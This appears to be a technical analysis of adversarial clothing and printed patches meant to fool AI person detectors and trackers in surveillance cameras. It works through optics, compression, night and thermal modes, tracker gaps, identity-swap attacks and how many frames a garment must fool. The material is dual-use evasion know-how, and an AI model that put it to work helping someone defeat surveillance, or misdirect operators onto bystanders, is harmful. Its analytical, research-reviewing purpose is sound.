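Many cameras have an anti-aliasing filter that slightly blurs the light before it reaches the sensor. Without it, stripes too fine for the sensor to record would appear as broad bands that are not on the cloth. The sensor blurs the picture again, because each of its elements averages the light that falls on it. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models the filter and the sensor as two blurs in sequence. A red and green check finer than one pixel comes out as a single muddy colour, and each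 pair of stripes must span at least two pixels to show up at all.

Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel. The image signal processor fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which softens the edges between colours. It also corrects for the colour of the lighting, reduces noise, and adjusts contrast and sharpness. Noise reduction can smooth away fine texture in a print, while sharpening exaggerates the edges that remain. Manufacturers choose these settings, so two cameras with the same sensor can produce different pictures of the same shirt.

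If the detector runs on a server, the camera normally compresses the video before sending it, usually with H.264 or its successor H.265. A detector inside the camera can work on the frames before compression. Either way, the software usually shrinks each frame to the detector's input size, which removes more detail.

### How many pixels a patch fills

The number of pixels a pattern gets depends mostly on distance. If the picture is $W$ pixels wide and the camera's horizontal field of view is $\varphi$, an object of width $s$ at distance $d$ spans about

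$$n = \frac{s\,W}{2d \tan(\varphi/2)}$$

pixels. Installers describe the same thing as pixel density, the number of pixels per metre at the place where a person will stand. They have long planned for 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 62.5 to observe, 125 to recognise and 250 to identify one. The table applies these densities to a patch 40 centimetres wide. The distances are for a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 90° field of view, and the last column assumes that the detector shrinks the frame to 640 pixels.

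| Purpose | Pixels per metre | Distance | Patch width in the frame | Patch width at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 25 | 38 m | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Observe | 62.5 | 15 m | 25 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Recognise | 125 | 7.7 m | 50 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Identify | 250 | 3.8 m | 100 pixels | 33 pixels |

Designs usually contain far more detail than this. Cheng and colleagues' patch is a grid of 200 by 133 coloured cells, printed 72 centimetres long. At 125 pixels per metre, its long side would cover 90 pixels in the frame and 30 at the detector, so each remaining pixel would blend six or seven cells in each direction. A camera with twice the resolution would double the numbers in the fourth column but would not change the last column if the detector still shrank every frame to 640 pixels.

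A new edition of the international planning standard, IEC 62676-4, replaced the 2014 edition in October 2025, according to Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026). *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), from the camera maker Axis Communications, lists the standard's seven levels as overview, outline, discern, perceive, characterize, validate and scrutinize. It gives the requirements for the two lowest as 20 and 40 pixels per metre, at which a 40-centimetre patch spans 8 and 16 pixels. Axis also warns that the levels apply to people looking at the pictures, and that software analysis needs different definitions. A camera that meets one of these levels may therefore give a detector more or less detail than it needs.

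The wearer also appears smaller the farther they are from the camera. At 25 pixels per metre, someone 1.7 metres tall is 43 pixels high in the frame and 14 pixels high in the detector's input. The detector may miss a person that small whatever they wear.

Some published tests were done much closer to the camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested a 24-centimetre patch worn by volunteers at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch was more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5. The paper calls 1.5 metres typical of "far-range" surveillance, but a camera mounted three metres up is 1.7 metres above the chest of even someone standing directly underneath. At 1.5 metres, this patch would be 154 pixels wide in the image from the camera in the table. To fill as much of the image from 10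 metres away, it would have to be 1.6 metres wide.

### Patterns designed for distance

Most attackers simulate a distant person only by shrinking the person and the pattern together. To test this shortcut, Cheng and colleagues printed 54 images on paper, photographed them from 4 to 40 metres away on five days, and compared the photographs with shrunken images. The shrunken images looked less like the photographs as the distance grew, and the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 on the team's scale.

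They then built a simulator with only 15 adjustable numbers, covering the air, the two blurs and the camera's picture adjustments. Its error stayed near 0.11 at every distance. For the air, they used a standard formula:

$$I_d = I_0\, e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I_0$ is a colour up close, $I_d$ is the same colour from distance $d$, $S$ is the colour of the sky behind it, and $\beta$ grows with haze. The sky term is the same for every colour in the pattern, so haze multiplies the difference between any two colours by $e^{-\beta d}$. The value of $\beta$ is about 3.9 divided by the visibility, defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. On a clear day with 20 kilometres of visibility, 40 metres of air removes less than 1% of the contrast. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, it removes just over half. In clear weather, most of the change therefore probably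 happens inside the camera.

In the simulator, the large shapes that worked best from 40 metres were not the ones that worked best from 4. At long range only the large shapes in a pattern remain visible, while at short range the detector responds to both large shapes and fine texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed the large shapes to work at a distance and the fine texture to work close up.

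In the physical test, five people held printed patches at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres and were photographed with a phone. The test stopped at 41 metres because the detectors could not reliably find anyone beyond that. The table shows average success against YOLOv5 over the seven distances. A detection counted only if its confidence and IOU were both at least 0.5.

| Printed patch | Average success rate |
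|---|---|
| Random colours | 5% |
| T-SEA | 42% |
| Team's method without the simulator or the near/far split | 22% |
| With the simulator | 65% |
| With both | 74% |

Varying the colours and noise more strongly during training, a simpler way to try to cover the effects of distance, made the pattern less successful. Success fell from 22% to 10% when the team made the variations 3 times as strong as usual, and to 8% when they made them 10 times as strong. A pattern has limited capacity, and training it against distortions that never occur probably wastes some of that capacity. The full pattern also worked on two other phones, with average success rates of 68% and 72%.

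The method also worked on clothing. From the front and back, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 76% of pictures on average, compared with 37% for a pattern made with an earlier method. From the side, the figures were 61% and about 46%. Ordinary clothes had almost no effect from either view, so distance alone did not cause the misses.

Cheng and colleagues also tested their printed patches on detectors that had not been used to compute them. The patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 26% to 63% of the time on six other models, and one computed on two versions of Mask R-CNN succeeded 75% to 87% of the time on five other models. These rates are much higher than those for Wu and colleagues' shirts, but a flat board of 72 by 50 centimetres is an easier surface for a pattern than a shirt.

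These rates could overstate how well the patterns work, for two reasons. They are averaged over seven distances, so a pattern could fail at one distance and still have a high average, and someone walking towards a camera passes through all seven. Some of the patterns also contain vaguely human shapes, and the team acknowledges that a detector may draw small "person" boxes on them, which can lower the success rate if the overlap rule is looser.

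### One scene, six cameras

The choice of camera can decide whether a patch works. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph the same scenes, in which one person carried a patch and another did not. Detection scores stayed fairly stable across cameras for the person without a patch but varied a great deal for the person with one.

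To make a patch that works on all six, the team trained a neural network to imitate an image signal processor. The network has six settings that control colour, tone and noise reduction. Unlike ordinary camera software, it lets the attacker calculate backwards through it and work out how a change to the patch will affect the processed picture. Training then alternates between two opponents. For 20 steps the program changes the patch to hide people, and for the next 20 it changes the camera settings to reveal them. In simplified form, the objective is

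$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\, \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x, f_{\theta}(p))\big]$$

where $f_\theta(p)$ is the patch $p$ after processing with settings $\theta$, and $s$ is the detector's score for the person in photograph $x$. This is a worst-case objective over camera settings rather than over surrogate detectors.

The table gives success rates in percent against a YOLOv5 detector, based on 20 photographs for each patch and camera.

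| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KU Leuven patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New method, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| New method, random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| New method, worst-case settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

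One photograph shifts a camera's result by five points, so small differences between cameras mean little. But the patch designed without a camera model ranged from 55% on the Sony to 85% on the Huawei, and its designers could not have predicted that gap by testing on only one of them. Using random camera settings was no better than using no camera model. Results improved only when the designers searched for the settings that hurt the patch most.

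Even so, the camera model explains only part of the new patch's lead over the older ones. The new method averaged 70% without the camera model, four times the KU Leuven patch's rate.

Wei and colleagues' digital results do not support their further claim that camera processing inherently weakens attacks. In these tests, processing made patched people harder to detect, even when the patch was not designed to hide them. The KU Leuven patch's success rate rose from 19.7% on unprocessed pictures to between 22.9% and 38.3% under four simulated camera settings. The rate for random noise rose from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%.

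None of the six devices is a surveillance camera, and the camera model leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) comes closer to surveillance hardware. Its patch succeeded 65% of the time in physical tests against YOLOv3-tiny running on smart cameras, and up to 82.28% of the time in digital tests against YOLOv7. The detectors differ, so the gap between the two rates does not measure the camera's effect.

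### Compression and motion blur

H.264 and H.265 compress video by dividing each frame into blocks and describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. The encoder stores the coarse patterns fairly accurately and rounds the fine ones, often to zero. Security video also usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so a patch 50 pixels wide has only 25 colour values across. A design that depends on fine colour contrast therefore loses more than one built from large light and dark shapes. If the camera has a limited data rate and the scene is busy, the encoder rounds more coarsely, so the quality of the adversarial pattern can change from one moment to the next.

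Wei and colleagues tested JPEG compression, which rounds blocks in a similar way but works on single pictures. On the real photographs, it lowered the success rate of their full patch only from 95.8% to 93.3%. It raised the success rate of the two weaker versions from about 70% to about 90%, perhaps because it removed detail the detector needed to find a partly hidden person. JPEG does not predict one frame from another, so we cannot tell from these results what happens to a moving pattern in heavily compressed video.

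Movement adds its own blur. While the shutter is open, the image of a walking person slides across the sensor and smears by

$$\text{smear in pixels} = \text{speed} \times \text{exposure time} \times \text{pixel density}$$

Someone who crosses the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.7 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. At 125 pixels per metre, this causes a smear of about 6 pixels, more than a tenth of the width of a 40-centimetre patch. At 1/250 of a second, the smear is less than 1 pixel. Sideways movement blurs vertical edges but leaves horizontal ones sharp, so the damage depends on the design. A five-centimetre smear can erase shapes five centimetres wide while barely changing the outline of the body. Cameras use longer exposures in dim light, so the blur is worst at dusk and indoors. Schack and colleagues' blurring test was digital, so it does not show how much this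 matters for someone walking.

### Night mode

After dark, many security cameras switch to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red that people can see. During the day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks this light. At night, the camera moves the filter aside and lights the scene with infrared lamps around the lens.

In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured two effects that can make a coloured print almost disappear in near-infrared images. At the infrared lamps' usual wavelength of about 850 nanometres, the sensor's red, green and blue elements respond almost equally, so the image is grey. Many dyes that look different in daylight also reflect about the same amount of infrared. A shirt printed in bright red and green may therefore look plain and pale, and a pattern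 designed for daylight may give its wearer no protection from the detector. A camera that lights the scene with white lamps at night would still record the pattern's colours.

Niu and colleagues also tested clothing designed for these cameras, which relies on differences in how materials reflect infrared rather than on colour. They photographed people from all sides and used a standard YOLOv5 model as the detector.

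| Distance | Ordinary clothes: detected | Uniformly bright clothes: missed | Designed pattern: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 32.64% | 76.22% |
| 4 m | 98.78% | 33.65% | 91.20% |
| 5 m | 96.30% | 28.27% | 96.36% |

The pattern worked better as the distance increased from three to five metres, unlike most daylight patterns. Up close, its dark areas no longer looked fully black, and the wearer's head, hands and feet were easier to make out. Niu and colleagues conclude that the attack is relevant to surveillance cameras, which are usually further away. But the improvement must stop at some distance, where the camera will blur the pattern's dark and bright areas together. The effect also depends on lamps mounted close to the lens. Moving them elsewhere would defeat the clothing but make the installation bulkier.

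In a digital test, retraining the detector on night footage made it easier to fool. The designed pattern's success rate rose from roughly 50% to 94%, and even randomly arranged light and dark areas succeeded 80% of the time. Niu and colleagues argue that night images vary so little that a detector trained on them performs poorly on anything unusual. But their night footage showed only 13 people, and a vendor with years of recordings might train a much more robust model.

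### Thermal cameras and combined sensors

Thermal cameras record the heat that bodies and objects give off, so they need no lamps, and dye has no direct effect on the picture. If a printed shirt has the same temperature all over, its pattern does not show.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single garment designed to fool both visible-light and thermal detectors. It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on a heater. One pattern then appears in visible light and another in the thermal image within 50 seconds. The researchers report success above 80% in rooms, a shopping mall and a street.

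The evidence for that figure is weak because the paper does not break it down by sensor or distance. In the digital tests, the visible pattern succeeded only 38.4% to 54.4% of the time on the Inria photographs, while the thermal pattern succeeded 80.2% to 88.6% of the time on a separate set of thermal pictures. For the physical test, the team used the ten patches that had done best digitally. Example pictures suggest that the shirt hides its wearer from both sensors up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the visible pattern becomes too small and blurred to work, but the thermal one still works.

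How well a garment works against a system with both visible-light and thermal sensors depends on how the system combines them. In an invented example, a printed jacket makes the visible-light detector miss its wearer 75% of the time, the thermal detector misses 5% of people whatever they wear, and the two detectors' errors are independent. If either detector can raise an alarm, the system misses the wearer 3.75% of the time. If both must detect a person, which an operator might require to reduce false alarms, the system misses the wearer about 76% of the time. This is why Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that results from visible light alone can misstate the practical risk in either direction. They also suggest treating disagreement between the sensors as a warning sign. Under that rule, the jacket would draw attention to its wearer whenever the thermal detector found a person and the visible-light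 detector didn't.

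## How many frames must a garment fool?

Xu and colleagues' T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames. A surveillance system records each person in many frames and combines the results, so the wearer's chance of getting past a camera may differ from 57%. The share of frames the detector has to miss depends on how the tracker links detections into a path and on what the wearer hopes to avoid.

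### How a path survives missed frames

Many trackers build on SORT, a simple design that Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, tested on pedestrians. For each person, SORT stores the position, size and speed of the box in the picture. It repeats four steps in every frame:

1. It predicts where each known person's box should be now, assuming constant speed.
2. It pairs the detector's new boxes with the predicted ones so that the total overlap is as large as possible, and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
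3. It corrects the position and speed of every path that received a box. A path without one moves on at its last known speed.
4. It starts a provisional path for each leftover box and deletes paths that have gone too long without a match.

For movement in one direction, the prediction and the correction are, in simplified form,

$$\hat u_t = u_{t-1} + v_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = \hat u_t + K\,(z_t - \hat u_t)$$

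Here $\hat u_t$ is the predicted position in frame $t$, $v$ is the speed, $z_t$ is the position of the detector's box, and $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the tracker gives to the detector. In a missed frame there is no $z_t$, so the tracker keeps the prediction.

In an invented example, a tracker starts a path after three consecutive detections and deletes it after five consecutive misses. The confidence threshold is 0.5.

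| Frame | Score | Box? | State of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Yes | Provisional, 1 hit |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | Provisional, 2 hits |
| 3 | 0.8 | Yes | Path A opens |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | A continues on prediction, 1 miss |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 2 misses |
| 6 | 0.4 | No | 3 misses |
| 7 | 0.6 | Yes | Box matches A, misses return to 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | No | 1 miss |
| 9 | 0.1 | No | 2 misses |
| 10 | 0.7 | Yes | Box matches A |

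The garment worked in half the frames, yet the operator still has one path from frame 1 to frame 10. If the same five boxes had appeared in frames 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, no path would have opened because there would never have been three in a row.

Trackers vary widely in how many missed frames they tolerate. Bewley and colleagues deleted a path after a single missed frame, and anyone who reappeared got a new identity. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, kept unmatched paths for 30 frames and treated new ones as provisional for their first three. They also stored up to 100 descriptions of each person's appearance so the tracker could recognise someone after a gap. This cut identity switches on a standard set of test videos from 1,423 to 781. An unusual print could make its wearer easier to match by appearance, as long as the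 detector still draws a box.

A tracker can bridge a long gap more easily if the person keeps walking at the same pace. At 30 frames per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres during 30 missed frames. If she stops, the predicted box ends up 1.4 metres ahead of her, and a tracker that relies on overlap alone will probably give her a new identity.

Newer trackers also use boxes that a threshold would normally discard. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) first matches boxes that score above 0.6 to existing paths, then compares the weaker boxes with the paths that still lack a match. In the paper's illustration, a partly hidden pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.1, but the path continues. Many papers would count a garment as a success if it lowered its wearer's score to 0.4, yet that drop would not interrupt this path. The same garment might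 still prevent a new path from starting, because only a high-scoring box can start one.

*ByteTraX* (2026) reports that ByteTrack still loses identities in its default configuration. But *ByteTrackV2* (2023) found that ByteTrack's results depend less on the choice of detection threshold than SORT's do, so an operator doesn't have to set the threshold as precisely.

### The chance of being missed in 28 frames

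The hacked Flock camera took about 28 images of a typical passing vehicle, so 28 frames is a reasonable size for one event. If the detector misses the wearer in each frame with probability $p$, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses all $n$ frames is $p^n$.

| Success per frame | Missed in all 28 frames |
|---|---|
| 57% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 90% | 5% |
| 98% | 57% |
| 99.6% | 89% |

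In ordinary video, 28 frames last less than a second. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross the view appears in 300 frames at 30 frames per second. Their garment would need a success rate of about 99.8% per frame to give them an even chance of never being detected.

But results from neighbouring frames are correlated, because the wearer's pose, distance and lighting barely change in a thirtieth of a second. If the detector misses her in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase test was an extreme case, with mostly all-or-nothing results. If the 28 frames are equivalent to only three independent frames, the chance of escaping detection in all of them is 0.57³, or about 19%.

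A slightly more realistic model gives a similar answer. Suppose each frame repeats the previous result with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise a fresh draw. Then

$$\Pr(\text{missed in all } n \text{ frames}) = p\,\big[\rho + (1-\rho)\,p\big]^{\,n-1}$$

With $p$ at 57% and $n$ at 28, the probability that the detector misses every frame is 0.08% for $\rho = 0.5$, 17% for $\rho = 0.9$ and 51% for $\rho = 0.99$. A reader can therefore infer very little about a whole event from a per-frame success rate unless the researchers also report how the misses were spread over time.

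The 19% figure also holds only if the garment works equally well in all three looks, which is unlikely if each is from a different angle. If the success rates are 90%, 60% and 21%, the average is still 57%, but the chance of escaping all three looks falls to 11%.

### Where the 98% figure comes from

The best-known figure for how reliable an attack has to be comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Jia, Lu and colleagues argued that attacks on a detector would rarely affect the tracker that uses its output. They used settings recommended in earlier work, which at 30 frames per second open a path after six detections and keep it through 60 missed frames. To erase an object that already has a path, an attack must therefore succeed in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues expressed this as a success rate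 of over 98%, which is 59 divided by 60.

The 98% figure is slightly too low. If a detector has a 59/60 chance of missing the wearer in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is only 36%. An even chance requires a miss rate of 98.9% per frame. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) repeat the 98% requirement and write that no attack on a detector has met it. *AdvTiles* has since reported 95% to 99.7% at several angles, but on rendered figures rather than people walking past a camera.

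Jia and colleagues tested their argument on 20 driving clips, with YOLOv3 as the detector and digital patches on the backs of vehicles. An attack that only erased the vehicle's box succeeded at most about 25% of the time before the 60-frame limit. Their own attack erased the box and put a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matched the false box to the vehicle's path, calculated a wrong speed from it, and sent the path in the wrong direction. When the real box returned, it no longer matched the path. With three attacked frames, this attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

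The basic mechanism also applies to fixed cameras. *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024), for example, describes a surveillance tool that uses SORT, with a trial period for new paths and a limit on missed frames. *Online and Real-Time Tracking in a Surveillance Scenario* (2021) describes a tracker that keeps following people through frames where the detector misses them.

The 98% figure itself applies less well to deployed systems. Jia and colleagues note that real deployments usually use smaller numbers than 60 and 6, and they also tested a tracker that deletes a path after five misses. The required success rate also depends on the frame rate. A system that analyses five frames per second and keeps paths for two seconds has a limit of 10 missed frames, and a garment needs a 93% success rate per frame for an even chance of reaching it. On the other hand, some of the erasure attack's successes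 came from the car turning while the target was missing, which made the tracker's prediction wrong. A fixed camera doesn't turn, so its paths should survive gaps more often.

The largest difference is that the 98% figure applies to an object the tracker is already following. Someone who walks into view wearing the garment has no path yet, and preventing the tracker from starting one is much easier than making it lose one.

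### Which success rate each aim requires

An evader may want to avoid an alert, avoid leaving a continuous path, or avoid leaving a usable image. The table gives the per-frame success rate needed for each goal over 28 independent frames.

| Aim | What has to happen | Rate for a 50% chance | Rate for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert, if one box triggers it | No box in any frame | 97.6% | 99.6% |
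| No alert, if it requires an open path | Never three boxes in a row | 67% | 83% |
| No continuous path, if the tracker deletes paths after 5 misses | Five misses in a row at some point | 56% | 73% |
| No continuous path, if the tracker deletes paths after 30 misses | No path opens in the first place | 67% | 83% |
| No usable image, if a box triggers the recording | No box in any frame | 97.6% | 99.6% |
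| No usable image, if the camera records anyway | Nothing the pattern can do | None | None |

The third row is a little optimistic, because five misses at the very start or end of an event don't split a path. The second and fourth rows apply to a tracker that opens a path after three consecutive boxes.

By these figures, the 57% T-shirt has a 23% chance of preventing a path from opening but almost no chance of avoiding every box. These chances are closer together when the detector's misses cluster. If each of three looks lasts about nine frames and the detector finds the wearer in either all of a look's frames or none, a single look in which it finds the wearer produces both a box and an open path. The T-shirt then has a 19% chance of avoiding both, and it would need a success rate of 79% per look to have an even chance.

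Breaking the path may also help the wearer little. An operator who finds two fragments with different identity numbers can see that they show the same person, and a rule that counts people may count the wearer twice. If the wearer's aim is to leave no usable image, one clear frame is enough to defeat that aim, whether or not the tracker started a path.

### Attacks that confuse identities

An attack can also spoil a path by attaching it to something else. Earlier attacks of this kind, including the one in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021), changed the pixels of the video, which a pedestrian can't do. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that there are still fewer attacks on multi-object trackers than on detectors, though tracker attacks are often closer to the harm that matters in surveillance.

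*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed patch that makes the detector draw an extra box, about the same size as the person's box and overlapping it. The tracker may then give the person's identity to the false box and a new identity to the person. In digital tests with ByteTrack, the patch scored 79.5 on the paper's measure of identity switches, compared with 7.4 for the KU Leuven patch and 6.0 for AdvTexture. Those two patterns were designed to hide people, and they lowered the overall tracking scores but did little to confuse identities.

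The physical evidence for this patch is much more limited. The team printed it on foam boards 50 centimetres square and showed a few example scenes. In one, the wearer's identity changed within 30 frames. White boards, black boards and an ordinary photograph had no such effect. The three patches worked only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 metres, and generally only within about 15 degrees of face-on. Long and colleagues leave clothing to future work. Even if the pattern worked on clothing, it would add boxes, so it would be more likely to trigger an alert than to prevent one.

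Wang and colleagues' attack uses movement instead of a pattern. A pedestrian approaches another and abruptly changes pace, so that the box the tracker predicts for each person lies closer to the other person. The tracker then swaps their identities or passes one person's identity to the other. The team filmed 40 trials of each of two manoeuvres from a rooftop and used YOLOv5 as the detector. The table shows how often an identity moved to the wrong person, with the rate for ordinary crossing paths in brackets.

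| Tracker | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The paper's much higher rates, up to 100%, come from a simulator in which the attacker could calculate every step and the detector's boxes were always accurate. In the real trials, the walkers were members of the research team and could not see the tracker's output.

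The detector found both people in this attack, so the attack would not prevent an alert or keep the attacker's picture out of a recording. It could also harm a passer-by, because an operator following a suspect's identity number could end up watching that person instead.

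## What can still identify someone whose body the detector missed?

When a garment keeps the detector from drawing a box around its wearer, the system doesn't record that a person was at that place and time. An investigator can still work from the wearer's face, clothes, car, friends or phone. Some of these cues are lost too, because they depend on software that starts from that box, but others don't involve the detector.

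| Cue | When a missed person box removes it | When it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The software looks for faces only inside person boxes | The software searches the whole frame, or an officer picks the image |
| Clothing | The search index describes only boxed people | The index covers whole frames, or someone watches the footage |
| Build | The software estimates size from the box | An officer measures the picture by hand |
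| Gait | The software cuts the walker's outline from a person box | The software outlines whatever moves |
| Companions | They wear working garments too | They wear ordinary clothes |
| Carried objects | The software describes them only as part of a person | The detector has separate labels for bags, umbrellas and so on |
| Vehicle | Never | Always |
| Phone signals | Never | Always |
| A viewer's memory | Nothing prompts anyone to look | Someone watches live, or reviews the recording |

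Police, licensing offices and phone companies keep records that can link a face, a number plate or a phone to a name. The other cues mostly link one picture of a person to another picture or to a witness's account.

### Cues that need no person box

An officer can estimate someone's height by marking the head and feet in a single frame. For a level camera mounted at height $h$ above flat ground,

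$$H = h\,\frac{y_{\text{feet}} - y_{\text{head}}}{y_{\text{feet}} - y_{\text{horizon}}}$$

Here $H$ is the person's height and each $y$ is a row of the picture, counted from the top. If the camera is 3 metres up, the horizon is at row 400, the head at row 520 and the feet at row 700, the person is 3 × 180/300 = 1.8 metres tall. An error of five pixels at the head changes the answer by 5 centimetres. Height is rarely enough to identify someone, but it can rule people out, and a print on a shirt doesn't change it.

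Gait recognition compares how people walk, usually from a series of outlines or the positions of their joints. Some software finds the outline by comparing each frame with a picture of the empty scene. Any printed pattern would interfere with this software less than a long, loose coat, because a print barely changes the wearer's outline. The software could still compare the wearer's walk if the camera saw enough steps from a useful angle.

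A companion can help identify the wearer even when the garment works. In every successful case in Xu and colleagues' digital test, the detector still drew a box around the wearer's companion, who might be able to tell an investigator who the wearer was. If the system saves a cropped picture of the companion, the picture may also show part of the wearer at the edge.

The system can still record objects that the person carries or rides. Detectors trained on COCO have separate labels for backpacks, handbags, umbrellas, suitcases and skateboards. If a pattern lowers only the "person" score, a skater's board could still produce a box labelled "skateboard" that moves along the pavement. A pattern that lowers objectness might also weaken detections of nearby objects.

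Flock's customers can look for a car without knowing its plate. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* gives the hypothetical example of a pickup truck with scratched paint and a dirt bike in the back. Schneier (2026) writes in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* that customers can also look for vehicles they believe are travelling together. He compares this with the US National Security Agency's use of location data to track phones that were habitually near each other, and notes that anyone with broad access to such data can do the same. An evader who leaves her car at home but carries a phone while walking with a friend can still be tracked through phone location data.

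People watching footage can recognise someone from one camera to the next without software. Schneier quotes 404 Media reporters who watched Flock livestreams the company had left exposed. They saw a man rollerblade down a path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and minutes later saw him again on another camera further along. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. If the software had missed him, the camera might not have zoomed in on him, but the reporters could still have recognised him if he was large enough in the wider view.

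### Five cameras instead of one

In an invented example, a woman walks past five cameras wearing a garment that gives her an 80% chance of getting past each one undetected. The 80% covers her whole walk past a camera, so this is already a very effective garment. If the results at the five cameras are independent, the chance that all of them miss her is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of the five sees her from behind, where the pattern is weak, and misses her only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%.

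Results at different cameras are rarely independent. If all five run the same vendor's model, a pattern will probably either fool it at every camera or fail at every camera. Similar angles and lighting also make the results more alike. If the result were always the same at all five, her chance of passing them all would be 80%, the same as her chance of passing one. But this can't make up for a pattern that works poorly from behind, because she can't be more likely to pass all the cameras than to pass the hardest one.

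Dependence can also work against her. Suppose the five cameras surround a square and face different ways, and her back is plain. Whichever way she crosses, exactly one camera sees her back and detects her. If she varies her direction evenly, each camera misses her on 80% of crossings, yet she never crosses undetected. For $n$ cameras with evasion probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the general limits are

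$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{missed by all}) \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i$$

| Evasion rate at each camera | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at all five | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 80% at four, 10% at the fifth | 0% | 4% | 10% |

A patch can work much less well in one camera's view than in another's. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021) computed patches with the KU Leuven method and pasted them onto the fronts and backs of people in footage from seven cameras. They placed the patches in one view, used the cameras' geometry to work out how the patches would look in the others, and ran YOLOv2 on every view. Recall fell by 94% in the best view for the attacker, from 17.35% to 1.04%, but by only 9% in the worst, from 22.97% to 20.85%. Even without patches, YOLOv2 missed most of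 the people in both views.

To remove that complication, the team photographed 18 people from seven angles in scenes where the detector found everyone without a patch. With the patch, recall was 39% at the angle used for training but 92% and 93% at the angles 30° to either side. When the team added one of those side angles to the training pictures, recall at that angle rose to 100%, so the patch still failed there. Tarchoun and colleagues suggest defending against patches with detectors that combine pictures from several cameras, because a patch would then have to work in every view.

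Cameras placed close together offer less protection against patches. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) set up three cameras side by side at the same height, as on the front of a car. Each camera fed a copy of YOLOv3, and the patches were meant to make the detector see an object of the attacker's choice. The three cameras gave some protection against patches made with older methods, but less against patches computed for several views at once. The team's own method was 11% more effective than the best earlier one. This setup is about as favourable to the attacker as a multi-camera system can be, because all three cameras use the same known model and have nearly the same view. Street cameras may have very different views, for example if they face each other from opposite ends of a block.

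The 10% figure for the rear camera in the example best fits a shirt printed only on the front, or one whose patterned back is covered by a rucksack. Clothes with a pattern all over can do much better from behind. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested a patterned shirt and trousers on evenly spaced frames from videos of two actors turning in circles. But it averages the results over the whole turn, which can hide an angle where the clothes work poorly.

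### Matching one person across cameras

Re-identification matches a person seen by one camera to a person seen by another, mostly by body and clothing. The software converts each cropped picture of a person into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train it to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. An operator submits one picture, the query, and the software ranks the stored pictures by similarity to it. "Rank-1 accuracy" is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person.

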